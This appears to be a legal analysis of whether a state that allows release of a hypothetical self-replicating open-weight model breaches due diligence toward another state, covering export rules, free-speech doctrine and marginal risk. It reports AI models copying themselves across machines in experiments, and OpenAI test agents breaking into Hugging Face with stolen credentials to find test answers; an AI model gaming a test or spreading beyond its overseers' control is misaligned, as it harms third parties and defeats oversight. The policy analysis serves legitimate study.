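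An EU member state that relies on the EU AI Act can show much more care than a state that exempts all open models. But the Act defines systemic risk by its effects on the Union's market and people, so a developer could comply without considering what the model might do to hospitals in a country outside Europe, which is the kind of harm the duty of prevention covers. In practice the difference may be small, since a model that spreads between computers would probably threaten countries both inside and outside the Union.

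### Whether any government looks for replication

Of these rules, only the European ones mention replication. The AI Act's preamble lists models that copy themselves among the dangers that deserve attention. A voluntary code of practice that experts drew up for the Commission in 2025 lists self-replication among the model abilities developers should consider when they look for systemic risks. Neither specifies which test to run or what result should delay a release.

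The commerce ministry's explanation of the Chinese draft doesn't mention replication, but two entries are relevant. The ban on self-altering malicious code might cover M if M used such code to break into critical systems. According to Jincheng Tongda & Neal, a separate licence requirement for AI agents depends on how long a sequence of tasks an agent can carry out, how often it succeeds and whether it can operate other systems. An agent that copies itself needs all of these abilities, but many harmless office assistants have them too. In the United States, the 2025 control depended on training operations, and the proposed audits concern models that build better successors, though a model can copy itself without improving anything.

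The numerical thresholds are a poor substitute for a test. Qwen3.6-27B, the open model that replicated most often in Air and colleagues' experiments, has 27 billion parameters, about one seventy-fourth of the Chinese limit. Training a model of that size would normally take far fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and probably fewer than the European threshold of 10²⁵. A rule based only on size can therefore miss some of the models best able to spread, although size is easy for officials to measure and large models may well be more dangerous in other ways.

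British evaluators test for replication directly, using the RepliBench tasks, but no government is known to require developers to pass such a test before publishing weights. State E therefore cannot accuse State A of skipping a check that other governments usually make.

### A shared standard or rival policies

State E could cite these policies as evidence that customary international law already obliges states to control dangerous open weights. Or it could cite them only to show what a careful state is able to do, which a court has to know before it can apply the due diligence standard.

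The evidence for a customary rule is weak. In the 1969 North Sea Continental Shelf cases, the International Court of Justice held that a practice creates custom only if states follow it because they believe the law obliges them to. Governments have not described their controls on model weights as legal obligations. In Global Times' *The 'technology export barriers' label cannot be pinned on China* (2026), a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences defends the October draft by calling export controls "a sovereign right", but a state is free to stop exercising a right. The commerce ministry came closest to accepting a responsibility when it called on countries to deal jointly with the proliferation of AI and the loss of control over it, but it presented this as policy.

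American and Chinese rules share a 10²⁶ threshold but use it differently. ChinaTalk traces the figure from a 2023 American executive order through the January 2025 export rule and California's SB 53 to the Chinese draft, and the Chinese ministry said it had referred to international practice. The export rule restricted closed weights but not published ones, SB 53 makes developers disclose their methods, and the Chinese draft requires licences but promises to grant them automatically for open releases. Officials seem to have agreed on a convenient way to measure models, but not on what a state owes its neighbours.

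State practice is much better evidence of what is feasible, because a government's motives hardly matter here. An export licence meant to protect trade secrets still requires an agency that can identify a model, receive an application and refuse it. China announced its registration system and started it on the same day, and a single letter from the US government led Anthropic to disable two models.

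Developers have also adjusted quickly. Ding and Anderson report that Tencent reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before releasing it in November, and that Moonshot did something similar with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Z.AI reviewed the security of GLM-5.3 and alerted organisations to weaknesses in their systems before it published the weights in August, two months before the draft appeared. Xiaojian Li, who founded the safety company Fangcun AI, told them that removing attack material from training data was a good compromise between cost and effect, though no method could eliminate the risk. These measures address hacking, which is only part of replication, but a state could ask for them without banning anything.

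A complete ban on open weights would be harder, and Meyers has questioned whether a government could enforce one. Officials can find the few companies able to train the largest models, but many more groups can train or retrain small ones, and anyone with a copy can upload it from anywhere. Developers can also move abroad. China has shown that a state with enough leverage can pursue them. Manus, a Chinese start-up that makes AI agents, had moved to Singapore when Meta agreed to buy it in December 2025, but a Chinese security review led to the deal's reversal, according to ChinaTalk. Under the draft, a sale like that would need a licence. A court could not expect most states to be able to pursue developers abroad in this way.

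State E needs to show that State A could have delayed the release of M or set conditions on it, not that a general ban would work. Showing this is much easier if an established company in State A trained the model and announced the release in advance. If M came from an anonymous hobbyist, State A could reasonably say that it had no chance to intervene. Whether State A's constitution would have allowed it to intervene is a separate matter.

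### What the practice shows about a state that does nothing

State A can cite other governments' practice in its defence. Most states have no rules on open weights, and the few that do allow nearly all releases. This suggests that a careful state does not have to forbid open release, and a court that found otherwise would set a standard that hardly any government meets.

State A's silence is harder to defend. The European Union requires developers of the largest models to report them to the Commission and assess them. China has a register for exports of listed technology, though its treatment of public uploads is uncertain, and American officials tested Kimi K3 before its weights were public. In each case the government could learn something about a powerful model early enough to react. A wealthy state that hosts such developers but has no way to learn about their models does less than all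 three. Most other states host no large developer, so their lack of rules is weak evidence of what State A should have done.

The date of the release matters too. In early 2025 the EU's duties for these models had not begun to apply and the American rule on closed weights was about to be withdrawn, so a state that did nothing was acting much like its peers. By the end of 2026, State A could have studied a working European law, a Chinese registration system, and published experiments in which open models replicated. It could have copied a small part of either set of rules without adopting all of it.

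A state's capacity limits how far this argument applies. A poor state whose only developer is a small company cannot run an office like the Commission's, but it can still ask the company whether anyone has tested the model and warn other governments.

State E's use of this practice is still weakest on replication, because other governments do not require a replication test for release. State E therefore has to rely on the experiments themselves and argue that State A should have responded to them before other governments did. The basic test is cheap, which helps State E's argument, but a court may be reluctant to call State A careless for not doing what no other government required.

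## Free expression as a limit on what the state may do

State A can also argue that it had no right to stop the developer because publishing M's weights is expression. The developer's staff chose what M learned from and how it behaves, and publication lets other people examine, criticise and build on the result. Requiring permission to publish is an especially suspect way to limit expression, because it lets officials silence someone before anyone has shown that the publication does harm. And a state cannot be at fault for respecting a right. If this argument is correct, State A could not lawfully have stopped the release, however dangerous M turned out to be.

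### Whether weights are expression

No court is known to have ruled on model weights, so lawyers argue from American cases about computer code. The First Amendment forbids laws "abridging the freedom of speech", and around 2000 three federal appeals courts considered whether this protects code. The courts had to consider both source code, which programmers write in a language people can read, such as Python, and object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs. Software translates source code into object code.

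In *Bernstein* (1999), a mathematician wanted to publish the source code of an encryption program without the licence that US export rules required. The Ninth Circuit ruled for him because cryptographers use source code to state their ideas precisely and check one another's work. The court withdrew its opinion to rehear the case, but the government let him publish before the rehearing, so the ruling is not binding. In *Junger* (2000), which concerned the same export rules, the Sixth Circuit went further and protected source code in general because programmers can use it to exchange ideas. *Corley* (2001) concerned a program posted online for unlocking encrypted DVDs. The Second Circuit accepted that even object code can be speech when one programmer sends it to another, but upheld the ban on distributing the program because the ban targeted what the program did.

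The developer of M could therefore persuade a court that publishing the model is speech and still lose the case. In *Corley* the Second Circuit applied intermediate scrutiny, under which a government may restrict speech incidentally if the rule serves an important interest unrelated to suppressing ideas and burdens speech no more than necessary. The Sixth Circuit chose the same standard in *Junger* but left a lower court to apply it, so it did not decide whether the export rules were valid. A rule against publishing models that copy themselves would apply regardless of the opinions the models expressed.

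The latest appeals ruling takes a narrower view of what counts as speech. In *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (Krause, 2026), a company wanted to distribute files for making guns on a 3D printer. Judge Krause, writing for a unanimous Third Circuit, held that the First Amendment does not cover purely functional code with no expressive purpose, use or intent. A court has to consider what kind of code it is, how people use it, who is communicating with whom, what the code is for and what, if anything, it communicates. She added that laws against distributing destructive viruses are not automatically unconstitutional, which weakens the position of M's developer.

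The answers to most of these questions count against protecting weights as speech. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that weights serve mainly as instructions to a machine, and that even a skilled engineer could not understand a model by reading its billions of numbers. He borrows the law professor Orin Kerr's example of a new padlock. Handing someone the padlock may be the best way to explain it, but that does not make it speech. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, reach the same conclusion by comparing weights to object code, which they say the Ninth Circuit declined to protect. That overstates *Bernstein*, in which, as Krause notes, the Ninth Circuit expressed no opinion on object code because it had no evidence of expressive uses.

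The developer's best arguments do not depend on anyone reading the numbers directly. Researchers study weights with computational tools to learn how models work, so a scientist who downloads M to do this gets information from it. Rozenshtein answers a similar argument about scientific data by saying people mainly use weights to run a model. That is true of M too, but under the Third Circuit's test the particular use matters, so sharing M with a few laboratories might qualify as speech where releasing it to everyone would not.

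Barthold (2026), in *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence*, makes a different argument, that developers make expressive choices when they select training data and set a model's guardrails. He uses it to defend AI outputs, but it extends fairly naturally to weights, which record those choices. Courts have hardly tested the argument. According to Lyons (2026), in *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?*, the first court to face the question was "not prepared" to hold that a language model's output is speech, and the case then settled. Even if courts accept the argument, it is stronger against a rule about what M says than against one about whether M can install itself on someone else's server.

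An American court would probably find some expression in the release of M and then decide whether the restriction was justified. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* predicts that a bill to restrict hazardous models would survive a First Amendment challenge, since courts have repeatedly upheld similar restrictions on source code, which is far more expressive than weights. No court has settled the question. The digital rights group CDT (2024) told the US government that it might have to tailor its rules on open models to the First Amendment. Vagle would build speech protections into any licensing regime for weights, whether or not weights turn out to be speech.

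### Permission before publication

A prior restraint is a rule that stops publication in advance. American courts presume that such rules are unconstitutional. In 1971, for example, the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War.

Mark and Scher distinguish a classic prior restraint, in which the government forbids private speech outright, from an administrative one, in which it runs a licensing procedure. To justify a classic restraint, a government must show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. Licensing can be lawful if the procedure has enough safeguards. Mark and Scher expect courts to treat licences for releasing models as administrative restraints and secrecy rules for AI research as classic ones. On that analysis, State A would have much more freedom to block the release of M's weights than to block a paper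 about M.

The safeguards come mainly from a 1965 case about film censorship in Maryland. The Supreme Court held that a censor must, within a short, fixed time, either allow a film or go to court to forbid it. The censor must prove its case there, and the court must rule promptly. For M, this could mean that the developer may publish after thirty days unless officials persuade a judge to extend the delay. British and American evaluators needed only seven days to report on Kimi K3, so thirty days would leave time for a basic replication test. It might not be enough to study how thousands of copies behave together, and officials would sometimes have to go to court with incomplete evidence.

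In 1979 a US federal judge ordered the magazine *The Progressive* not to publish an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar information, so no appeals court decided whether the order was right. A government could cite the order to support holding back M. In the equal-model variant, where a similar model is already public, the developer could cite the government's decision to drop the case.

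### The international test

The First Amendment binds only the United States, so an international court would turn to article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. The treaty has more than 170 parties, including the United States, but China has signed it without ratifying it. Article 19 protects the freedom to seek, receive and impart "information and ideas of all kinds, regardless of frontiers". The Human Rights Committee, the expert body that monitors the treaty, explained in its *General Comment No. 34* (2011) that this freedom covers all forms of expression and the means of spreading them, including electronic ones.

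The American debate about functional code matters less under a definition this broad. An international court could assume that publishing weights falls under article 19 and ask whether the state may restrict it. The words "regardless of frontiers" also mean that researchers in State E have an interest in receiving M, even while their government complains that State A allowed its release.

Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights allows a restriction if the law provides for it and it is necessary to protect the rights or reputations of others, national security, public order, public health or morals. The UN Human Rights Committee also requires the restriction to be proportionate and the least intrusive way to achieve its aim. The state must identify the precise threat and show a "direct and immediate connection" between the expression and the threat. The Committee's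 views do not bind states, but the International Court of Justice has said it gives them great weight.

Article 19 does not rule out prior restraint, and the European Court of Human Rights also permits it in principle, subject to very careful scrutiny. The American Convention on Human Rights is much stricter. Its article 13 forbids prior censorship, with a narrow exception to protect children. The developer would have a stronger case if State A were Brazil or Mexico, which are parties to that convention. State E would have to argue that testing whether M can break into computers is not censorship, because the officials never judge M's ideas.

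### Running the standard case through the test

State A has no law on releasing weights, so a last-minute order to stop the developer from publishing would probably fail the first requirement. But a state can hardly use as an excuse a gap in its law that it had time to fill. The Committee requires a law to be precise enough for people to follow and not to give officials unlimited discretion. A power to block "dangerous models" would be too vague, but a law could define replication and specify how officials will test for it.

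The June 2026 order that led Anthropic to disable two models is a poor example to copy because it was an unpublished letter. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, which represented Bernstein in the 1990s, objects that the government imposed these controls on one company without clear and fair standards, but accepts that the cybersecurity risks of advanced AI may eventually justify limited rules.

A legitimate aim should be the easiest requirement to meet, although the victims in the standard case live abroad. States usually invoke national security and public order to protect themselves, and State A could do so here because M's copies would threaten its own hospitals as well as State E's. The "rights of others" is the better ground, since the phrase is not limited to residents and plainly includes a patient's right to life. A state whose real motive was to protect its companies from foreign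 competition would have no legitimate aim.

Necessity is harder to show. M does nothing until somebody runs it, and in the stranger variant somebody also has to retrain it, so State A could argue that publication has no direct and immediate connection to harm. State E could answer that publication is the last point at which any restriction would work.

The two bodies of law also require different amounts of evidence. Under the 2025 climate opinion, plausible indications of danger oblige a state to pay attention. Under article 19, a state that restricts expression must identify the precise threat. State A might therefore know enough about M to owe State E some care but too little to justify a ban. It could still lawfully take less restrictive measures, which require less evidence.

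A permanent ban on publishing M would be the hardest to justify. In the easy-test variant, M had replicated only on machines that testers had deliberately weakened, and a court could reasonably conclude that this evidence does not outweigh the loss to everyone who wants to study or use the model. Evidence that M could spread despite ordinary defences would probably change the result. A ban on all open weights would fail even then, because it would cover thousands of models that cannot replicate.

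A delay for testing is much easier to defend. If M passes, the developer publishes the same weights a few weeks late. A delay can be lawful even in the untested variant, where State A has no evidence about M itself, because testing is how a state finds out whether a stricter measure is necessary. The state could reasonably limit the requirement to models that score at least as well on general benchmarks as those already known to replicate. Most hobbyists could then publish without asking permission. The main risk is an indefinite delay, which would amount to a ban that the state never had to justify.

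Under staged access, the developer first lets selected users work with M and publishes the weights later, if at all. This preserves some of the research but lets someone decide who counts as a researcher, and scientists without well-known employers are likely to lose out. The weights can also leak. In early 2023 Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its LLaMA model, and within about two weeks someone had posted them online. State A would do better to have selected users work with M on the developer's servers, although some research needs the weights.

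The developer could also publish a paper describing M without the weights. This protects the part that is most clearly expression, and readers could still learn how the developer built M and how well it performs. But other scientists could not check the results or look for dangers that the developer missed. If State A never allowed the release of the weights, the restriction would amount to a ban on M and would need the same justification. If the restriction lasts only while officials test M, publishing the paper makes the delay less burdensome.

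State A could therefore have required a short delay before release, set by law and subject to court review, and let the developer publish its paper in the meantime. Article 19 probably allows this in all four variants of the standard case. The developer's freedom of expression may excuse State A for not banning M, but it does not explain why State A did nothing.

### A treaty right and a constitutional right

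State A might argue that a treaty protecting free expression barred it from stopping the release. This is a real defence, because under *Bosnia v. Serbia* a state may use only means that international law permits. But it succeeds only if every measure that could have helped was unlawful. Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights permits proportionate restrictions on expression, so the duty of prevention may require a state to use one without conflicting with that article.

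State A might instead mean that its own constitution prevented it from acting. Suppose its supreme court had ruled that weights are speech and that the government may never license them. That ruling would bind State A's officials, but it would not excuse State A under international law. Under the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, international law alone determines whether a state's conduct is internationally wrongful. The Permanent Court of International Justice, the predecessor of the International Court of Justice, held in 1932 that a state cannot invoke its constitution against another state to escape its international obligations. Otherwise any state could reduce its obligations to other states by changing its own law.

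The *Alabama* arbitration applied this idea to due diligence. During the American Civil War, a private shipyard near Liverpool built a warship, the *Alabama*, for the Confederacy. American diplomats warned the British government, but the ship sailed in 1862, took on its guns outside Britain and destroyed dozens of merchant ships. Britain argued that its law had given it too little power to act. In 1872 the arbitrators rejected this argument and awarded the United States 15.5 million dollars in gold for the damage done by the *Alabama* and other ships. The facts come close to the standard case, since a private business made something in one country that became fully dangerous elsewhere. However, the two governments had agreed by treaty on the rules the arbitrators would apply, and Britain denied that those rules had been law in 1862.

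State A can still cite its constitution to explain some delay. Due diligence requires only measures that are reasonably available, and a government may need months to pass a law that its own courts will accept. A court could consider that time when deciding whether State A acted too slowly. But it would still expect State A to have taken steps that need no statute, such as testing M, because these restrict nobody's speech.

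American officials have no ruling of this kind to cite, but they do have a tradition of exempting public material. Harvard Law Review describes an exception in US export rules for software already widely disseminated, and traces it to First Amendment values. A state that exempted open weights for this reason would still have to explain why it did not test M.

### The bird flu papers

Biologists had a similar dispute in 2011, when two teams made the H5N1 bird flu virus spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Ron Fouchier led one team in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other at the University of Wisconsin. In December an American advisory board recommended that the journals leave out the details others would need to repeat the work. In February 2012 experts convened by the World Health Organization favoured full publication, and in March the board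 changed its mind after seeing revised papers.

The Dutch government told Fouchier he needed an export licence before sending his manuscript to *Science*, an American journal, because European Union rules control the export of technology with both civilian and military uses. He applied under protest, the government granted the licence in April 2012, and *Science* published the paper in June.

Fouchier's employer, Erasmus Medical Center, challenged the requirement in court. The European rules exempt basic scientific research and information already in the public domain. In 2013 a Dutch district court held that neither exemption applied. An appeals court set that ruling aside in 2015 on procedural grounds, leaving unsettled whether a European state may require a licence for a scientific paper of this kind.

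The episode is still useful to State E, because a government reviewed a publication that nobody could have withdrawn once it was out, and the researchers published in full a few months later. The Dutch licence is also harder to justify than a review of M would be, because a manuscript is plainly expression. Fouchier's paper explained how to make the virus, which stayed in a secure laboratory, whereas publishing M's weights is closer to handing out the virus.

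### The printed-gun files

According to Huang, the U.S. State Department told Defense Distributed, a Texas company, in May 2013 to take down files that let anyone with a 3D printer make a plastic pistol. The department cited arms export rules, and people had already downloaded the files more than 100,000 times. The company sued in 2015, arguing that the order was a prior restraint. In 2016 a federal appeals court refused to suspend the restrictions while the case continued, but it did not decide whether they violated the First Amendment. The government settled in 2018 and agreed to let the company publish. Several states went to court to block the settlement, and the federal courts never finally decided whether the files are speech.

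In 2018 New Jersey's attorney general threatened to sue the company, and in November the state made it a crime to distribute printable gun files to anyone in New Jersey without a manufacturer's licence. The company now screens customers and refuses unlicensed people in the state and everyone outside the United States. Its challenge to the law led to the Third Circuit's ruling of February 2026.

That ruling left the law in force but did not settle whether gun files are speech. The company had not explained which of its files the law covered or what they expressed, and it had turned down a chance to add these facts. According to Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026), the decision improves technology companies' chances of protection for code they can show to be expressive. The developer of M would have to supply that evidence too. The gun company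 stressed that its files "do not self-execute", and the developer could say the same of weights, which do nothing until someone runs them. But once someone connects M to a harness, M can carry out every later step itself, whereas a person has to print each gun.

The Third Circuit refused in April to rehear the case (Knapp 2026, *Third Circuit won't revisit ruling upholding New Jersey ghost gun file restrictions*). In its August petition to the Supreme Court, Defense Distributed (2026) argued that the appeals courts disagree and asked whether the First Amendment covers communicative code "without more". By late September the justices had directed New Jersey to respond (Edwards 2026, *SCOTUS Directs New Jersey AG to Respond in 'Code Is Speech' Case*). They do not normally take a case without a response, but they may still decline this one. If they took it and ruled for the company, the developer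 of M would have a much better case in American courts. The ruling would not affect what the United States owes other countries.

New Jersey's approach would also do little for State E. Restricting who may receive a gun file can reduce the number of guns in one state, because most people who want a gun there will not search for a copy of the file elsewhere. With M, a single careless or malicious recipient anywhere would be enough to cause the harm.

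## The argument that one more release adds little risk

Even if State A could lawfully have delayed M, it may argue that a delay would have protected nobody, because criminals could use other models and a rival would soon have published an equal one. This argument is about M's marginal risk, which is the harm State E can expect over some period if the developer publishes M, minus the harm it can expect over the same period if the developer does not. The second figure is the baseline. If several equally dangerous models are already public, the baseline is high and M's marginal risk may be close to zero, however dangerous M is.

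The definition's baseline includes only what is already available, but State A's claim about a rival adds a model that does not exist yet and may never appear.

### How the idea entered policy

The idea became prominent in debates about open models through Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They set out six steps for assessing a danger:

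1. Identify the threat and who would carry it out.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the defences that already exist.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk.
5. Ask how easily people could defend against the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

They applied these steps to seven earlier studies, each about a different kind of misuse, and found the analysis incomplete in six. In their own assessment, open models added little risk in the automated search for software flaws, because attackers already had tools for this and defenders could use the models too. They judged the added risk considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent, because open image models had made these much easier to produce and good defences were hard to find.

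Kapoor and colleagues did not offer the framework as a complete basis for deciding whether to release a model. It does not weigh benefits against risks, and it cannot deal with dangers nobody has thought of. They also left out scenarios in which AI systems take control, and their seven kinds of misuse did not include replication. The framework would apply fairly well to a criminal setting M loose, but not to a model that spreads without anyone directing it.

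The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) adopted the idea in a 2024 report that President Biden had ordered. The agency counted a risk as marginal only if it was greater for open models than for closed ones, greater than the risk from other technology (including smaller AI models), and greater than the risk from open models already published. It found too little evidence to justify restrictions at the time or to rule them out for the future.

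NTIA also noted that researchers mostly study models after their release, so the evidence that would justify withholding a model under its test may arrive only once the model is public. NTIA warned against reading the test as permission to release an unsafe model whenever equally unsafe systems already exist.

M would probably meet the condition about closed models, since a closed model that tried to replicate would first have to steal its own weights. The comparison with older technology is less clear. Computer worms have copied themselves between machines for decades, and in 2017 one called WannaCry disrupted hospitals across England. But WannaCry spread through a single flaw in Windows that Microsoft had already corrected, so installing one update stopped it. Air and colleagues found that copies of an AI agent can use a different weakness on each machine. However, M needs far more powerful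 hardware than a worm, which runs on almost any computer. State A's argument is strongest on the last condition, which depends on which other models are public.

### The case for openness in 2026

Supporters of open release point out that closed models are dangerous too. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 ran on unpublished models that OpenAI was testing. According to OpenAI, the models broke in to look for answers to the test, using stolen credentials and previously unknown software flaws. The programmer who blogs as antirez expects the first serious AI incident to happen inside a leading laboratory in a similar way, and considers open weights the mildest of the risks.

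The attack shows that the baseline risk is above zero. It is weaker evidence that releasing M adds no risk, because OpenAI, unlike M's developer, could shut down its agents.

Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), the industry letter of 24 July, is the best-known statement of the case for openness. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), the sudden success of Kimi K3 prompted the letter while the Trump administration was considering action against open models, including sanctions on some Chinese laboratories. The letter first had 25 signatories. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 by 2 August, including OpenAI, which signed later.

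The companies accept that open weights carry "real and distinct risks". But they argue that closed models can also be breached, be misused or fail in ways outsiders cannot see, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. They add that defenders need models as capable as those the attackers use. They ask policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions", preferring evaluation and protections tied to demonstrated harms. Tying protections to demonstrated harms suits fraud, which causes many small losses that a government can learn from, but it suits replication badly because the first demonstrated harm could be an outbreak that nobody can stop quickly.

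Dario Amodei replied three days later on the website of Anthropic, which had not signed the letter. He denied ever seeking a ban and called open models without dangerous abilities a public good. He also thought it pointless to stop American businesses from using Chinese open models, since legitimate businesses are unlikely to be the ones misusing them. He disagreed with the letter on narrower points, doubting that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop or that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. His example was biology, where a capable model might quickly help someone make a dangerous virus while a defence would take years.

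This example applies only partly to M, because an administrator can repair a server much faster than a government can vaccinate a population. Amodei's remedy applies well, though. He wants mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models before release, whether open or closed.

Commercial interests affect both sides. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open-weight risk stance* reports critics' charge that Anthropic is protecting its business from cheaper competitors, while many of the letter's signatories sell chips, hosting or services that customers need to run open models. But neither side argued against testing, so the letter offers little support to a state that allowed M's release without examining it.

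Hugging Face's response to the attack is the best evidence that open models help defenders. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), staff needed to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the intruder. They first tried leading models hosted by other companies, but the providers' safeguards could not tell an investigator from an attacker and blocked the requests. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, an open model, on their own machines and finished in hours work that usually takes days. Running the model themselves also meant that the log, which contained stolen credentials, never left the company. Hugging Face added that its experience was no argument against safeguards on hosted models.

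GLM-5.2 is also the model that completed the whole process of replication in Anthropic's simplified test. A state therefore can't always give defenders the model they need and keep a model that can replicate from criminals, because the two may be the same model. But if State A says that M adds little danger because similar models exist, it also has to accept that M probably adds little for defenders, who can use those models too. Hugging Face, for example, already had GLM-5.2.

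### The measured gap between open and closed models

Two organisations have measured how quickly open models catch up with closed ones. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK institute AISI tested models on 70 separate hacking tasks, from novice to expert level, and on simulated network attacks that require a sequence of many steps. Epoch AI, a research group, used an index that combines results from many benchmarks. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open model and found the last date on which no closed model was clearly better.

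| Measurement | Open model | Closed model of similar ability | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, separate hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| AISI, separate hacking tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro (April 2026) | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 5 months |
| AISI, simulated network attack | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Just under 7 months |
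| Epoch AI, general index | Best open model each day | Best closed models to date | 4 months on average |

Epoch AI's average gap rises to six months if the open model has to outscore the closed one, rather than match it within statistical uncertainty. The group thinks its estimate may be too low, because open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks and companies don't always release their best closed models. AISI found that the gap had narrowed from between six and ten months in 2025, while Epoch AI's average had grown slightly from three months.

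Neither organisation tested replication, and AISI warns against using its results to infer abilities other than hacking. Hacking and replication are probably connected, since an agent that spreads by breaking into machines needs to hack. But open models may lag by a quite different amount in replication. In Air and colleagues' tests, the best open model matched GPT-5.4 but fell far behind Claude Opus 4.6.

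The bigger difficulty is that both organisations compared open models with closed ones, while State A's argument depends on how long another developer would take to publish an open model equal to M. That gap can be much shorter. On Epoch AI's index, GLM-5.1, released on 7 April 2026, scored 149.9, and Kimi K2.6, released thirteen days later, scored 151.6, a difference well within the margin of error. This supports State A's claim that rivals match each other within weeks in general ability, but nobody has shown the same for replication.

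Open models' lag behind closed ones also gives governments a warning, which helps State E. NTIA called the interval between a closed model gaining an ability and an open model matching it the "policymaking runway". On that reasoning, Opus 4.6's high success rate was an early sign of what open models might soon do. State A could have used the following months to prepare a test.

Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* (August 2026) draws a more relaxed conclusion from a lead of about six months. It advises people worried about AI to let events take their course, because governments act readily after a first small disaster and hardly ever before one. The essay makes an exception for a hostile superintelligent AI, because acting after the first disaster would be too late. A replicating model may also deserve an exception, since a government that reacts to the first outbreak can stop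 later releases but cannot recall M. Waiting may be unlawful for a state, though it is sensible for campaigners with limited political influence. If State A knowingly waits for a small disaster and it happens in State E, State E suffers the harm that prompts State A to act.

### Two calculations with invented numbers

All the numbers in these two examples are invented, and they only show how the reasoning works.

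Suppose State E has a 2% chance of a serious outbreak in any year, and ten developers in ten states each publish a model that raises that chance by one percentage point. The first release takes the risk from 2% to 3%, and the tenth takes it from 11% to 12%. Each developer measures the risk its model adds to the level at the time of release, and correctly reports one point. If governments intervene only when a release adds at least five points, none of them does, though the risk to State E has grown sixfold.

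Measuring each release by its percentage increase in risk makes later developers look more careful than earlier ones, even when each adds the same amount. If the risk starts at 2% and each release adds one percentage point, the first release raises it by half and the tenth by only one-eleventh. Measuring the tenth release against the original 2% would also be unfair, because its developer would then be held responsible for the risk added by the other nine. Governments need to know both how much risk each release adds and the total.

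An added risk of one percentage point a year may not be small. If an outbreak would cost State E $10 billion, each release adds an expected loss of $100 million a year, far more than a basic replication test costs.

Now suppose that only M is at issue, and that State A expects a rival to publish an equal model four months later. Each month that at least one such model is public adds half a percentage point to the chance of an outbreak in State E, and a second equal model adds nothing. State A considers the risk over the next two years.

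| | Rival certain to publish | Rival 80% likely to publish |
|---|---|---|
| Added risk if the developer publishes M (24 months) | 12 points | 12 points |
| Added risk if the developer withholds M | 10 points | 8 points |
| Marginal risk of M | 2 points | 4 points |

If the rival is certain to publish, M adds only four months of exposure, or two points of risk. If there is a one-in-five chance that the rival never publishes, the marginal risk doubles. (Adding monthly chances slightly overstates the totals.) State A would probably say in both cases that somebody else was going to publish anyway.

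The calculation also treats every month as equally dangerous. The four months that M adds are the earliest, when defenders have had the least time to prepare, so they are probably more dangerous than average.

The rival's decision also depends partly on State A's. A company may publish because a competitor has just done so, and its government may excuse the release by pointing to M, so that each state cites the other. By late 2026 State A couldn't assume that rivals would always publish, since Alibaba had withheld the weights of its latest Qwen model and China had proposed licences for the largest models.

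### What State A can deny

A small marginal risk might help State A argue that M posed no relevant risk, that the state took due care, or that the release did not cause the harm. These arguments have very different chances of success.

Article 2 of the International Law Commission's 2001 articles defines the relevant risk and contains no rule for subtracting the harm that other activities might cause. A dam above a village remains dangerous even if an equally weak dam stands behind it. In the equal-model variant, M can still disable State E's hospitals, so State A would find it hard to call the release harmless.

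Someone who uploads another copy of a file that millions of people already have adds hardly any risk. State A will say the same of publishing M, because an equal model was already public. The 2025 climate opinion, which covers activities that are insignificant in isolation, gives State E only part of an answer. Its reasoning fits the ten releases in the first example, because their risks add up as emissions do. But a criminal may simply use a second equal model in place of the first, so the two models' risks may not add up.

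Two models are rarely perfect substitutes, however. One may run on cheaper processors and so be able to infect more machines, even if both succeed equally often in a laboratory. Defenders who have learned to recognise one model's files may miss the other's. State A would have to show that M added no risk in practice, which it cannot do from benchmark scores alone.

State A's argument that it was not careless is weaker. Since *Bosnia v. Serbia*, a state cannot defend itself by showing that its best efforts would have failed, and "a rival would have published anyway" is a defence of that kind. Marginal risk still affects how much State A had to do, because the care required is in proportion to the danger. If M added little risk, a permanent ban would be excessive but a short test would not, and State A needs the test to show this. OpenAI compared gpt-oss with existing models before calling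 it no more dangerous than they were. In the untested variant, State A has no results from which to make such a comparison.

The argument is strongest when State A uses it to dispute causation, especially if State E seeks compensation. In *Bosnia v. Serbia* the Court found a breach but ordered no compensation, because Bosnia had not proved that the killings would have been averted had Yugoslavia tried to stop them. State A could likewise be found in breach and owe no compensation. Much would depend on when the outbreak happened. If it came three months after the release in the four-month example, no equal model would yet have been public, and State A could argue only that State E would probably have suffered the harm later. If it came a year after the release and the rival had published on schedule, State A would have a much stronger case.

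### The first release and the tenth

A state gains most by delaying the first open model with a dangerous ability. NTIA reasoned that restrictions work best before an ability first appears in an open model, because it may be impossible to withdraw the model afterwards. By the tenth release, the weights of nine similar models are already on computers around the world, so stopping the tenth protects State E much less than stopping the first would have. It would be odd for the law to require the same measures in both cases.

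But if the rule were strict only with the first release, developers would have a reason to wait for someone in a careless state to go first, after which everyone else could publish freely. The least careful government would in effect set the standard for all the others. NTIA's warning about equally unsafe systems applies here, and a court that wants the duty to have any effect would probably follow it.

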